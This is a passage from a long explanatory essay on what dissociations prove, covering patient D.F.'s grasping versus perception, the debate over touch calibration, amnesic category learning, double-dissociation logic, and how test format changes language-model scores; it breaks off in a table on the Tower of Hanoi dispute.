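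Experiments on monkeys provide more direct evidence. When researchers temporarily shut down an area at the back of the intraparietal sulcus, both the dorsal and ventral streams responded less to curved surfaces, and the monkeys got worse at telling such surfaces apart.

These interactions make the theory more realistic but harder to test. Goodale and Milner can attribute D.F.'s failure at an action to missing input from the ventral stream, and her success at a judgement to input from the dorsal stream. An explanation that can fit any result is of little use unless it also predicts which results to expect.

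Milner says the theory predicted D.F.'s difficulty in acting after a delay and, once he and Goodale had worked out its implications, her difficulty in judging weight by sight. He acknowledges that it did not predict her difficulty with more than one orientation, or any of the ways the dorsal stream helps perception. Her results with delays are therefore a better test of the theory than her results with the T-shaped slot, which Milner and Goodale explained only after seeing them.

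## D.F. when the object is removed or cannot be touched

Goodale and Milner's theory predicts that D.F. should lose her skill with an object if she has to wait before acting on it. Goodale, Jakobson and Keillor (1994), in *Differences in the Visual Control of Pantomimed and Natural Grasping Movements*, tested this with the kind of block she picks up well when it is in front of her.

### A two-second wait

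D.F. looked for five seconds at a block 2.5, 3.5 or 5 centimetres wide, then closed her eyes. About two seconds later she heard a tone, opened her eyes and reached out. In one set of trials the block was still there and she picked it up. In another the experimenters had taken it away, and she had to pretend to pick it up. They also tried a 30-second wait.

D.F. opened her hand wider for the widest block than for the narrowest on nearly every trial when the block was still there. After it was removed, her hand openings for the two blocks overlapped completely, even with a delay of only two seconds.

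Ten healthy women still opened their hands wider for wider blocks when they mimed the grasp after a wait of two or 30 seconds. They reached more slowly than in real grasps, and their average maximum opening fell from 93 to 85 millimetres. They also tended to open the hand to one size and hold it there, rather than opening it wide and then closing it. The longer wait made almost no difference.

If the dorsal stream stores little or nothing, as Goodale and colleagues think, a person miming a grasp must use a remembered perception of the block. D.F. had not perceived the block's width, so she had no memory of it to use.

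A test with 12 other healthy women supports the idea that the brain prepares a grasp at the last moment. They wore goggles that hid their view for two seconds and then cleared, and they did not know whether the block would still be there. When it was, they grasped it as promptly and normally as when they knew what to expect.

Evidence for the effect of delay also comes from another patient. Whitwell and colleagues cite their study of a young woman with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. She opened her hand to fit objects she could not perceive, but only when she reached for them immediately.

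### Could she have forgotten the block?

D.F. has some memory problems, so she may simply have forgotten the width. But she could remember the position of one object among eight identical ones for 30 seconds, and after the wait she still moved her hand about the right distance. Distance was easier to remember than width, though, because the positions differed by at least 10 centimetres and the widths by no more than 2.5.

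She could also mime well when she already knew an object's size. Whitwell and colleagues note, for example, that her hand opens wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. In the 1994 experiment she mimed picking up six familiar things, from a hazelnut to a grapefruit. How wide she opened her hand correlated with their size at 0.85, compared with 0.98 when she picked up the real things. She evidently understood the request to mime and could shape her hand without an object in front of her.

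D.F. can show a named width with her hand, so her hand was not the problem either. Her answers correlated at 0.78 with the named widths, within the healthy women's range of 0.57 to 0.90, but at only 0.10 with the widths of blocks she looked at.

These tests leave a small gap because they do not show that D.F. could keep the size of an unfamiliar block in mind for two seconds. She already knew how big a grapefruit is, and a spoken width is easy to repeat to oneself. Since she recognises things well by touch, an experimenter could let her feel a block with her eyes closed, take it away and ask her to mime picking it up. If she opened her hand by the right amount, poor memory could not explain her failure with blocks she had only seen.

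Unlike D.F., I.G., who has optic ataxia, could look at an object, wait, and then use her memory of it to guide a real grasp. On some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the object during the wait, and her hand opening still reflected the one she had seen earlier. One would expect this if her perception was sound and the delay let her rely on it.

D.F.'s posting results fit the theory less well. After a delay, she could post a card as accurately as healthy people, although she was less accurate than they were when landmarks and the sight of the moving hand were available. If her dorsal stream stores nothing and she never perceived the slot's angle, she should have failed throughout. She may have remembered where the ends of the slot were, since her memory for positions is good, but she could also have remembered the positions of a block's two edges.

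### The empty space behind the mirror

When a block is removed, D.F. can no longer see or touch it. Goodale and colleagues attributed her failure to not seeing the block, but being unable to touch it could also have contributed.

With a mirror, experimenters can show people an object and separately control whether there is anything to touch. An object in front of the mirror appears to stand behind it, and the experimenter can put a real copy in that place or leave it empty. Bingham, Coats and Mon-Williams (2007), in *Natural prehension in trials without haptic feedback*, tested healthy people this way. When there was never anything to touch, people reached slowly and opened their hands less, much as they do when miming. But if they felt a real object on some trials, their grasps stayed natural on the trials without one. Bingham and colleagues suggested that people normally use touch to calibrate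 their grasps, and that miming looks odd because there is nothing to touch.

Thomas Schenk then tested D.F. with a mirror, in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012). She saw a cylinder in the mirror and reached behind the mirror to where the cylinder seemed to be. When a matching cylinder was there, she opened her hand wider for wider cylinders. When nothing was there, her hand opening was no longer related to the cylinder's width, even though she could see the cylinder the whole time and did not have to remember it.

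Schenk pointed out that the usual comparison between grasping and reporting is unequal, because D.F. feels the block's width each time she grasps it but feels only her own hand when she estimates the width with her finger and thumb. Perhaps she sees the block equally poorly in both tasks, and touch lets her make up for it when she grasps. If so, her good grasping is not evidence of a separate visual system for action.

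Touch could not do this alone. The experimenters present objects in an unpredictable order, so feeling one does not reveal the width of the next. D.F. must still get some information about width by sight, and touch can only help her convert it into the right hand opening. In a simple version of this account, her hand opening is

$$g = a + c\,s$$

where $s$ is a weak visual signal that rises with the object's width, and $a$ and $c$ are settings that she corrects by touch.

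Whitwell and Buckingham, in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, similarly read Schenk as proposing that touch calibrates visual information about where things are relative to the hand. In 2006, Schenk had argued that D.F. succeeds whenever such hand-centred information is enough. She had that information in the empty mirror and still failed, so his earlier explanation cannot account for the result unless calibration is added.

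However, wrong settings are not enough to explain D.F.'s estimates. Halving $c$ would make the slope of her estimates shallower but leave the correlation high. For the correlation to be near zero, either the settings would have to change greatly from trial to trial, or the signal would have to be almost useless, in which case touch could not make it usable.

### Reaching for air and reaching for the wrong width

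Milner, Tzvi Ganel and Goodale replied in 2012 that closing the hand on air is miming, even if the person can see an object there. On their account, miming depends on perception, so D.F. would fail in the mirror task with no object to touch for the same reason that she failed after a two-second wait. They argued that the dorsal stream keeps control of a grasp only if the hand touches something at the end.

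Schenk answered that grasping uses both vision and touch. Both sides therefore agree that D.F. needs some contact with an object, but they disagree about why. Schenk thinks she uses contact to learn where her finger and thumb ended up, which improves her next grasp. Milner and his colleagues think she needs only confirmation that something is there.

Whitwell and colleagues tested this by always putting an object of the same intermediate width behind the mirror, while the cylinder or block that D.F. saw varied in width from trial to trial. Touch therefore gave her no information about whether she had opened her hand by the right amount for the object she saw.

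On Schenk's account, this should have been worse for her than having no information. If everything she feels is, say, 4 centimetres wide, the setting that best fits her experience is $c = 0$, which means opening her hand by the same amount whatever she sees. Her grip scaling should have weakened as she learned this, but it was excellent.

Schenk's account also predicts that D.F. would estimate widths better if she could feel the blocks. Whitwell and Milner report in *DF's Visual Brain in Action II* that her estimates stayed at chance, even though she picked up each block immediately after estimating its width and so had accurate information about her mistakes.

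The constant-width experiment is the stronger evidence against Schenk. In the estimation experiment, D.F. felt the block at the end of a separate grasp and may have used what she felt to correct only her grasping. A stricter test would put the block between her finger and thumb while she was still holding them apart to show its width.

*The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* describes a similar experiment by Jason Chan and Matthew Heath with healthy people. They mimed grasping an object after seeing it in an illusion that changed its apparent length. When the experimenters then put an object of the true size between the person's finger and thumb, the illusion affected the miming much less. So people can use touch to correct a mimed grasp, although D.F. did not use it to correct her estimates.

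### Touching only the table

Another part of the 1994 study is relevant to this dispute. Two years after the delay experiment, Goodale and colleagues showed D.F. a block and asked her to imagine an identical one 7.5 centimetres to the side. She then mimed picking up the imaginary block while the real one stayed in view. Her hand openings varied a lot, and those for the narrowest and widest blocks overlapped, which never happened when she grasped the real ones. Goodale and colleagues took this as further evidence that she could not mime actions towards objects she saw.

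They had not compared her directly with healthy people doing the same version of the task. Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, compared her with eight healthy women and reached a different conclusion. D.F.'s slope was significantly above zero and within the normal range, and miming did not reduce it significantly more than it reduced the other women's slopes.

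The researchers think the table explains her success. The blocks were only a centimetre high, so her fingers must have touched the table as she pretended to pick one up. She could see the block as she reached and feel something solid at the end, although touching the table gave her no information about the block's width. Whitwell and colleagues also cite a study in which she opened her hand to fit flat pictures of blocks on a table.

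The comparison with eight women could easily have missed a moderate deficit. A slope also does not measure how much the hand varies from trial to trial, which had worried Goodale and colleagues in 1994. And D.F. had grasped the real blocks 36 times just before she mimed, so Schenk could reply that her grasps were still calibrated.

The table below compares Schenk's explanation with the later version of his opponents' view, in which D.F. needs to see the object as she reaches and to touch something at the end of the reach. The comparison assumes that any benefit from earlier touch fades quickly.

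| What D.F. did | If touch corrects weak vision | If she needs live vision and any contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasped a block in front of her | Scales her grip | Scales her grip | Scaled |
| Mimed after the block had gone | Does not scale | Does not scale | Did not scale |
| Reached behind the mirror for a matching object | Scales her grip | Scales her grip | Scaled |
| Reached behind the mirror for air | Does not scale | Does not scale | Did not scale |
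| Reached behind the mirror for an object of constant width | Scaling fades | Scales her grip | Scaled |
| Mimed beside a visible block and touched the table | Does not scale | Scales her grip | Scaled, but with more variation |
| Reached for a flat picture of a block | Does not scale | Scales her grip | Scaled |
| Estimated the width, then picked up the block | Estimates improve | Estimates stay poor | Stayed poor |

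The results favour Schenk's opponents, but they had not predicted all of them. In 1994 Goodale and colleagues expected D.F. to fail when she mimed beside a block, and they thought she had failed. After Schenk's experiment, they gave touch a larger role in their explanation and treated the same data as evidence for the revised view. The constant-width experiment is a better test because they designed it to distinguish the two explanations.

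### Healthy people reaching for air

If reaching for an object that isn't there is miming, healthy people should move differently when there is nothing to touch. Whitwell and colleagues tested this in the second experiment of their 2015 study. Twenty-five people reached for cylinders 3.5, 4.8 or 6 centimetres wide, which they saw through glass or in a mirror. In some mirror trials, there was nothing behind the mirror. In another condition, they openly mimed grasping an imaginary cylinder to one side.

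When the space behind the mirror was empty, people reached more slowly and opened their hands less than when they could feel a cylinder. Their hand opening also changed more with the cylinder's width (a steeper slope). Their speed and slopes did not differ significantly from those in open miming, but their reaction times and maximum hand openings fell between those for miming and those for real grasping, so reaching into the empty space was not identical to miming.

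The mirror itself also affected grasping because it hid the moving hand. Even when there was a real cylinder to grasp, people opened their hands wider and had shallower slopes with the mirror than with the glass. The difference disappeared in another group of 18 people who could see nothing once they began to reach. This effect does not confound Schenk's main comparison, because the mirror was there whether or not D.F. could touch the cylinder.

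Whitwell and colleagues argue that without touch people switch from automatic control of the hand to slower, more deliberate control based on perception. The steep slopes fit this, because people's slopes are also steep when they show how wide something looks. A simpler explanation is that, with nothing to knock over, people may leave out the usual extra opening, open the hand to the cylinder's apparent width and stop. Their hands did behave like this when there was nothing to touch, with much the same slope during the reach as at the end. The same visual estimate could therefore guide the hand in both tasks, and the experiment does not establish that a different visual stream takes over.

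*Pantomime-Grasping*, a 2016 study, argues that researchers have underestimated the role of touch by attributing the difference between miming and real grasping mainly to how people use vision. Its results support the idea that healthy people use touch to calibrate their grasps, and that knowing beforehand whether they will feel an object affects how they grasp. This fits Bingham and colleagues' findings. It is also compatible with the evidence from D.F., because healthy people may fine-tune their grasps by touch even if touch does not explain how she can grasp at all.

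Christiansen, Christensen and colleagues (2014), in *A Common Representation of Spatial Features Drives Action and Perception*, compared action with report differently, by briefly showing healthy people a barely visible bar on a screen. Each person first placed a finger and thumb on the bar's ends and then pressed keys to report its length and angle. The two responses agreed far more often than chance would predict. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that one estimate of length and angle guides both, at least in healthy people. But because people always touched the screen first, they may have based their reports partly on how far apart their fingers had been.

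### What miming depends on

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what miming is. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* reports that researchers once treated it as an expression of perception but now increasingly think that both the dorsal and ventral streams contribute. In one experiment with healthy people, an illusion of tilt affected mimed grasps mainly towards the end of the reach. The dorsal stream may therefore have guided the hand towards the object, with the ventral stream doing more to determine the final grip.

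Professional magicians also provide evidence that miming is not a single ability. When they mimed a grasp beside a real object, they opened their hands wider than the object, as people do in real grasps, but untrained people did not. The magicians lost this advantage when they mimed from memory. They seem to need to see the object to mime a convincing grasp, just as D.F. needs to see it to match her grip to its size.

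Schenk and other critics have not dismissed Goodale and Milner's theory altogether, and Schenk and Hesse (2017) accept that it gave a good account of a surprising set of observations in D.F. But the newer view of miming makes it harder for Goodale and Milner to explain how she grasped when there was no cylinder behind the mirror. If both streams contribute to miming, D.F.'s dorsal stream should still have contributed something, because the cylinder was in view throughout. Her grip scaling should have weakened, but it disappeared. To explain why, Goodale and Milner need evidence of how feeling nothing at the end of one reach stops the dorsal stream from setting the hand's opening earlier in the next.

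## What the patients have in common and what a dissociation can prove

Amnesic patients lack a memory of having learned a task, whereas D.F. lacks a percept of the shape in front of her. Both fail wordless tests as well as verbal ones, so their problem is not simply an inability to put something into words. Researchers inferred from both cases that one brain system produces the skill and another produces the report.

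### From two scores to two systems

The term "double dissociation" comes from a 1955 paper by Hans-Lukas Teuber, who later worked with Brenda Milner on H.M. He started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Even if patients with this damage did well by touch, vision might just be easier to disrupt than touch. He therefore wanted a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had trouble with touch but not sight.

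Teuber thought such a pair would be conclusive. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, argues that no science has conclusive proof, because a theory that explains the evidence always goes beyond it. A pair of patients can at most show that one theory explains the evidence better than its rivals.

In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. H.M. fitted this view. He could still repeat six digits, so his operation might have removed something that only long-term memory needed. But a man known as K.F., whose left parietal lobe was damaged after a head injury, learned new material normally even though he could recall only the first of two digits. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested this to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists then moved towards models in which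 information can reach long-term memory without passing through the store that holds spoken digits.

### One weakened memory that looks like a selective loss

Much of the evidence from amnesia consists of single dissociations, with no second group of patients who do the reverse. One weakened memory could produce a result like that. Suppose that people choose between two items, and that their chance of being right is

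$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{ks}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $s$ is the strength of the person's memory and $k$ is how easily the task uses it. In this invented example, controls have a strength of 2 and patients a strength of 1.

| Task | Controls | Patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($k=3$) | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| Hard ($k=1$) | 92% | 76% | 16 points |

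The patients have half the normal strength of the only memory there is, but they nearly match the controls on the easy task because nobody can score above 100 per cent. A researcher who saw only these scores might well conclude, wrongly, that amnesia spares whatever the easy task measures.

Making the easy task harder removes this ceiling, but the gap also shrinks near the bottom of the scale. At $k=0.6$, the controls score 80 per cent and the patients 66. At $k=0.2$, they score 61 and 56, a difference that a study with a dozen people in each group would probably miss. The patients would then look normal on the task that controls find harder, so researchers need to check more than whether the "spared" task is the easier one.

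A single strength can't produce every pattern of scores, though. Since $\Phi$ always rises with $s$, the patients must score at least slightly lower than the controls on every task. Someone with no memory at all ($s=0$) must score 50 per cent on every task, whatever $k$ is. Research on category learning has tested both predictions.

### Patterns of dots

In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Squire made 40 patterns by moving the dots of one original pattern, the prototype, which they kept hidden. Amnesic patients and healthy people pointed to the centre dot of each pattern, with no hint that the patterns had anything in common. The experimenters then told them that all the patterns belonged to one category, and asked which of more than 80 new patterns also belonged to it. The patients did as well as the healthy people.

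For a separate recognition test, everyone saw five patterns eight times each and later had to tell them from new ones. The patients did worse than the controls on this test. The controls were right about 60 per cent of the time on categories and 80 per cent on recognition, much like the invented controls at $k=0.2$ and $k=0.6$.

Knowlton and Squire concluded that people learn categories with a different system from the one they use to remember individual items. Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, explained the results with a single memory system. In their model, people store every pattern they study. On both the categorization and recognition tests, they add up how similar the test pattern is to all the stored ones and answer "yes" if the total is high enough. Patients differ from controls only in a sensitivity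 setting, which determines how sharply memory separates one pattern from another.

Low sensitivity impairs recognition more than categorization because the two tests used different patterns. The 40 patterns in the category test resembled each other, so a new member matches most of them fairly well, and many rough matches still add up to a high total. The five patterns in the recognition test were not alike, so an old pattern closely matches only its own stored copy. If that match becomes less distinct, old patterns are hard to tell from new ones.

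The model fitted the 1993 results well. Nosofsky and Zaki also lowered sensitivity in healthy people by testing them after different delays, and the scores closely matched those of the 1993 patients and controls. The thesis *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory* reproduced the same dissociation in healthy people by giving them less time to study. Delays and shorter study times weaken a memory but do not remove a brain system, so the dissociation alone cannot show that amnesic patients have lost one.

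Defenders of separate memory systems pointed to E.P., who in two studies scored at chance on every test of conscious memory but learned categories normally. If both abilities drew on one memory and E.P. had none of it, he should have been guessing on the category tests too.

However, he may have learned the category during the test. In *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training*, Palmeri and Flanery (1999) told healthy volunteers that they had been shown patterns too briefly to notice, when there had been none. The volunteers still categorised the test patterns better than chance. Many of the test patterns resemble each other, so an attentive person can work out what they have in common as the test goes on. This requires only immediate memory, which amnesic patients usually keep.

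To measure what patients learn before a test, experimenters need to compare trained and untrained patients. Bozoki, Grossman and Smith did this in 2006 with people who had mild Alzheimer's disease, using drawings of invented animals. The patients who had seen the training animals did better, and benefited about as much as healthy people did. This is fairly good evidence that people with badly damaged conscious memory can learn a category. The finding may not extend to dot patterns, because training with them gave Palmeri and Flanery's volunteers no measurable advantage.

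Another reply challenges the one-memory model directly. According to *Journey to the Center of the Category*, people often compare a new pattern with the prototype, a sort of average, rather than with each stored example. They accept patterns close to the prototype much more readily than distant ones, and the difference is larger than models based on stored examples predict. An imaging study, *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, found evidence in the hippocampus of stored examples but not of a prototype. If that is right, hippocampal damage might do little harm to prototype-based category learning.

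Amnesic patients do not learn every category normally. In *Memory Processes in Classification Learning*, they could learn to classify dot patterns but were severely impaired at learning which of three Italian Renaissance artists had painted a picture. The controls recognised the individual paintings very accurately, and remembering them probably helped with the classification.

The other prediction, that patients should always score slightly lower, has held up better. In the early studies with dots and invented animals, controls consistently did a little better than patients, though the difference was not significant in any one study. When Zaki pooled more than a dozen experiments on category learning in 2004, the controls' advantage was significant. But she combined several kinds of task, and the controls may have used some conscious memory during the test, as they can with word stems.

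The original dot-pattern result is therefore weak evidence for a separate system, and the comparison of patients with and without training is better evidence. Nosofsky and Zaki's model also explains only some of the abilities that amnesia spares. It explains how one store of patterns can support two judgements about them, but it was not designed to explain how H.M. got better at tracing a star.

### When two patients cross over

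A second patient with the reverse pattern may rule out a single weakened system, depending on what "reverse" means. In the next invented example, both tasks rely on one resource, and brain damage has left patient A with more of it than patient B.

| Patient | Resource left | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 90 | 70 |
| B | 25% | 10 | 30 |

Patient A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B does the opposite. This apparent double dissociation arises because performance on task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Davies credits Shallice with identifying the problem and with the solution of comparing the patients with each other on each task. A does better than B on both, as expected if A has more of the resource both tasks use.

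One shared resource cannot produce a crossover, in which A beats B on task 1 and B beats A on task 2. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the amounts that the patients have left, and let $f$ and $g$ give the scores on the two tasks. If both scores rise with $s$, then

$$f(s_A) > f(s_B) \Rightarrow s_A > s_B \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(s_B) > g(s_A) \Rightarrow s_B > s_A$$

and the two conclusions contradict each other.

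D.F. and R.V. show a crossover dissociation. D.F. gripped the wooden pebbles better than R.V., but R.V. was better at judging whether two pebbles had the same shape. A single supply of shape information can't explain both results, because each woman would need to have more of it than the other.

The argument assumes that more of the shared resource improves performance on both tasks. That assumption fails for something like caution, which may help a person proofread but slow them down on a timed task. Two people who differed only in caution could therefore each outperform the other on one of the tasks. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter test that they called reversed association. It requires one comparison in which one score rises while the other falls, and another in which both scores rise together, which a difference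 in caution alone could not produce.

Kadlec and van Rooij write in *Beyond Existence* that a crossover is enough to reject a single process if both tasks improve when that process improves. If one task might get worse, researchers need a reversed association. Better shape information should help with both gripping and judging, so the crossover is enough for D.F. and R.V.

Kadlec and van Rooij also point out that a reversed association can occur even when the underlying processes are not independent, correcting a claim by Dunn and Kirsner. Suppose that a runner's fatigue always rises with her effort. As her effort increases, her speed may rise and then fall, while her score on another task keeps rising. Her speed and that score would show a reversed association even though effort completely determines fatigue.

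For memory, the reverse cases are harder to find. Reber notes that nobody has seen brain damage that impairs every form of implicit memory and leaves conscious memory intact, so researchers have to look for the reverse case one skill at a time. Even category learning involves more than one skill. People with Parkinson's disease, which affects the basal ganglia, learn dot patterns normally but do badly on some category tasks in which they find out after each answer whether they were right.

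### Crossovers without separate modules

A crossover shows that one shared strength is not enough to explain both patients' results, but it does not show that the brain has separate modules, meaning components that do different jobs. Shallice gives the example of two people with blind patches in different parts of the visual field. One sees things 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not 15 degrees away, and the other does the reverse. The damage has affected different cells, but the cells do the same job for different parts of the visual field.

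Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found a double dissociation in an artificial neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Some damage made the network worse at abstract words, such as "truth", and other damage made it worse at concrete words, such as "table", even though it had no separate component for either kind.

*Commentary on Thomas* explains how this happened. The network had one set of connections that ran forward from spelling to meaning and another that looped back, so that a word's features of meaning could support each other. Concrete words had more of these features than abstract words, so they depended more on the loops, while abstract words depended more on the forward connections. Damage to either set therefore did more harm to the kind of word that depended more on it.

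Someone who tested two damaged copies of the network might have inferred that it had separate modules for abstract and concrete words. The network did have parts that contributed differently, but not a separate part for each kind of word. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria considers his disagreement with Plaut to be more about terminology than conclusions. When he damaged networks without this kind of division between parts, he generally found only single dissociations, in which regular items survived better than irregular ones. He found an exception when he compared common irregular items with rare regular ones.

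*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose performance varied along a bell curve, and the cases at the two ends looked like a double dissociation. Researchers also tend to notice extreme cases. Two decades of testing make it very unlikely that D.F.'s results came from chance variation on the day of a test, but they do not rule out an unusual effect of damage to one complicated system.

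For this reason, it is valuable to have evidence that does not depend on finding a striking patient, such as the experiments that used magnetic pulses to disrupt grasping in healthy people. The location of the damage also helps. Teuber's definition required the two patients to have damage in different places, but psychologists later dropped this condition. Davies argues that findings about location can make a double dissociation better evidence for one theory of the mind over another. Nick Chater similarly thinks researchers must judge each case alongside other evidence, because double dissociation is not a reliable general method for discovering how the mind is organised.

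### What a test of awareness has to ask

All these arguments also assume that the patients could not report the information they were using. In 1994 David Shanks and Mark St. John set out two requirements for showing that someone has learned without awareness. The test of awareness must measure knowledge of the information the person actually used, and it must be as sensitive as the test of performance.

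The first requirement matters when, for example, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then sort new strings by whether they follow the rules. Amnesic patients can do this as well as healthy people. Few people may be able to state the rules, but someone could sort fairly well just by knowing that many of the strings began with VX. An experimenter who asked only for the rules would miss this knowledge.

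The formula for a two-way choice illustrates the second requirement. A person with a memory strength of 0.5 would get 86 per cent right on a task with $k=3$. On a test of awareness with $k=0.5$, she would get 57 per cent right on average. With 20 questions, she would need 15 correct answers to score significantly above chance, and would do so only about 8 times in 100. The experimenter would usually conclude that she had learned without awareness, even though she had used the same memory on both tests.

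This problem affects some research on sequence learning in amnesia. Miller, Kennard and colleagues (2024), in *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning*, describe an earlier study in which amnesic patients showed on an indirect test that they had learned a sequence, but could not reproduce it. They were also at chance in telling short pieces of the sequence from new ones.

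The recognition test probably tested the right information, since someone who knows which position follows the last two can both react faster and recognise a short piece of the sequence. But the healthy controls were at chance too, so the test was not sensitive enough, and the patients' failure is poor evidence that they were unaware of what they had learned. Their failure to reproduce the sequence is also hard to interpret, because producing a sequence is more demanding than reacting to one.

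The 1984 word-stem experiment meets the requirements better, because both tests had the same target words and the controls' higher scores on cued recall show that cued recall could detect conscious memory.

The same requirements apply to D.F.'s estimates of a block's width, with perception in place of memory. Sensitivity is not much of a problem, because healthy people's estimates of the same blocks are almost perfect and the information that guides D.F.'s grasp is strong enough to make her grip scaling nearly normal. If her estimates used that information as her grasp does, they should have followed the block's width at least roughly.

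It is less certain that D.F.'s width estimates test the information her hand uses, because she may aim her finger and thumb at the two edges separately. In a fairer test, she would hold a finger still near the block and say, for one edge at a time, whether it was to the left or right of her fingertip. She would have to answer immediately, so that she could not first imagine reaching for the block. If she was usually right about both edges but still could not judge the width, she would be able to report the positions that guide her hand but have difficulty relating them to each other.

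## Language models that fail one form of a test and pass another

A language model is a computer program that continues a text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. It answers a question by producing one token after another according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called parameters, which the model's developers adjust during training.

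Neither E.P.'s score on pairs nor his score on sorting was enough to describe what he had learned. Researchers who test language models have a similar problem, because testing the same ability in a different way can sharply change a model's score.

### Asking about grammar and measuring it

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) borrowed the idea of auxiliary task demands from research on children. Other researchers had already found that models do better on some forms of a test than on others. Hu and Frank asked whether demanding forms lower the scores of less capable models more, as they seem to do with younger children. They tested 13 freely available models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, on four abilities.

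| Ability | More demanding form | Less demanding form |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | The model writes the missing digits in a pattern | Researchers compare its probabilities for a set of possible answers |
| Reflective reasoning | The model answers a word problem that has a tempting wrong answer | Researchers compare its probabilities for the right answer and the tempting one |
| Word prediction | Researchers ask which word comes next in a passage, then measure the probability of the right word | Researchers measure the probability of the right word straight after the passage |
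| Grammar | The model says which of two sentences is more grammatical | Researchers compare its probabilities for the two sentences |

One grammar item consists of the sentences "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding form, the model is given both sentences with numbers and has to answer 1 or 2, so it must handle a question about language and connect each sentence to its number. In the other form, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each sentence, without asking it a question, and it passes if the grammatical one is more probable.

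Models generally did better on the less demanding forms, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for every ability except reflective reasoning. On the grammar question, the Pythia and OLMo models scored barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model at ten points in its training, and they could detect analogical reasoning and word prediction earlier with the less demanding forms.

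Part of the gap may come from guessing. For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured it as a difference in log odds,

$$G = \ln\frac{p_L}{1-p_L} - \ln\frac{p_H}{1-p_H}$$

where $p_L$ is the proportion right on the less demanding form and $p_H$ the proportion right on the more demanding one. A model that scores 80 and 50 per cent has a gap of about 1.4. But suppose that a model knows nothing. It will get 50 per cent when there are two answers to compare and perhaps 1 per cent when it has to write its own, which gives a gap of 4.6. A large gap in a small model is therefore not always a sign of hidden ability.

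In the reflective reasoning results, comparing the right answer with a tempting wrong one gave the smallest models credit for problems they could not solve. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The smallest models slightly preferred right answers to tempting ones, but they had a much stronger preference for answers that were neither right nor tempting.

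The grammar results are better evidence of a hidden ability, because guessing scores 50 per cent on both forms of the test. However, the trend with model size was only just significant in these results ($p = 0.046$).

Choosing an answer is not always easier than producing one. Hu and Frank cite a study in which models did worse when they had to choose, possibly because its designers had deliberately made the wrong options tempting. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests of whether models grasp what speakers mean. Researchers usually test models either as listeners or as speakers, then treat the result as a measure of general competence without checking whether it carries over to the other role.

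A model may also fail because it is doing the wrong task. In an n-back test, a standard test of working memory, a person sees a series of letters and compares each one with the letter $n$ places earlier. Weaker models do badly when $n$ is 2 or 3. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) compared the probabilities models gave to answers that fit different values of $n$. It traced one weak model's failure to misunderstanding the task rather than to a limit on memory.

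### Counting with commas and with section signs

Hu and Frank tested only models from 2024 or earlier, but the performance of much newer models still depends on the form of the test. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

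One leading model counted up to 89 copies of the letter "a" with commas between them, but only up to 19 with section signs (§) instead. Changing the form of the answer made less difference. When Dai and Fan asked seven model configurations to write the number in words instead of digits, the median capacity stayed the same.

The scores depend more on the model than on punctuation. When Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in capacity, on a logarithmic scale, and the combinations accounted for 6 per cent. But among six more closely matched models, the shares were 39 and 30 per cent. The form of a test therefore matters most when someone ranks models of similar ability.

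Dai and Fan also fitted a simple formula to estimate the count from the internal activity of those six models. At lengths the models could handle, the formula's rounded estimate from the early layers was exactly right 69 to 96 per cent of the time. Beyond those lengths, the early signal still rose with the number of items, but no layer gave the exact count. The models had kept some information about quantity that did not reach the answer, but they did not hold an exact count that the question had failed to elicit.

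A model also does not necessarily use the information that researchers can read from it. When Dai and Fan edited the signal for the count at the end of the prompt, the answer almost never changed, but shifting the signal across the items changed the answer in three of the six models.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi, which some researchers had mistaken for a test of H.M.'s procedural memory, became the centre of a dispute about language models in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used four puzzles whose size they could vary to test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For the Tower of Hanoi, a model had to list every move, naming the disc and the pegs it moved from and to, and a simulator checked the list.

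The models did well with a few discs, began to fail at 7 or 8, and then scored almost zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached this point, although they had room to write much more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a general ability to solve planning problems.

A long list is a severe test, because one wrong move spoils it. If a model gets each of the $2^n-1$ moves for $n$ discs right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance of a faultless list is

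$$P = p^{\,2^n-1}$$

The table gives this chance for a model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right. The last column uses an estimate of 10 tokens per move.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a faultless list | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
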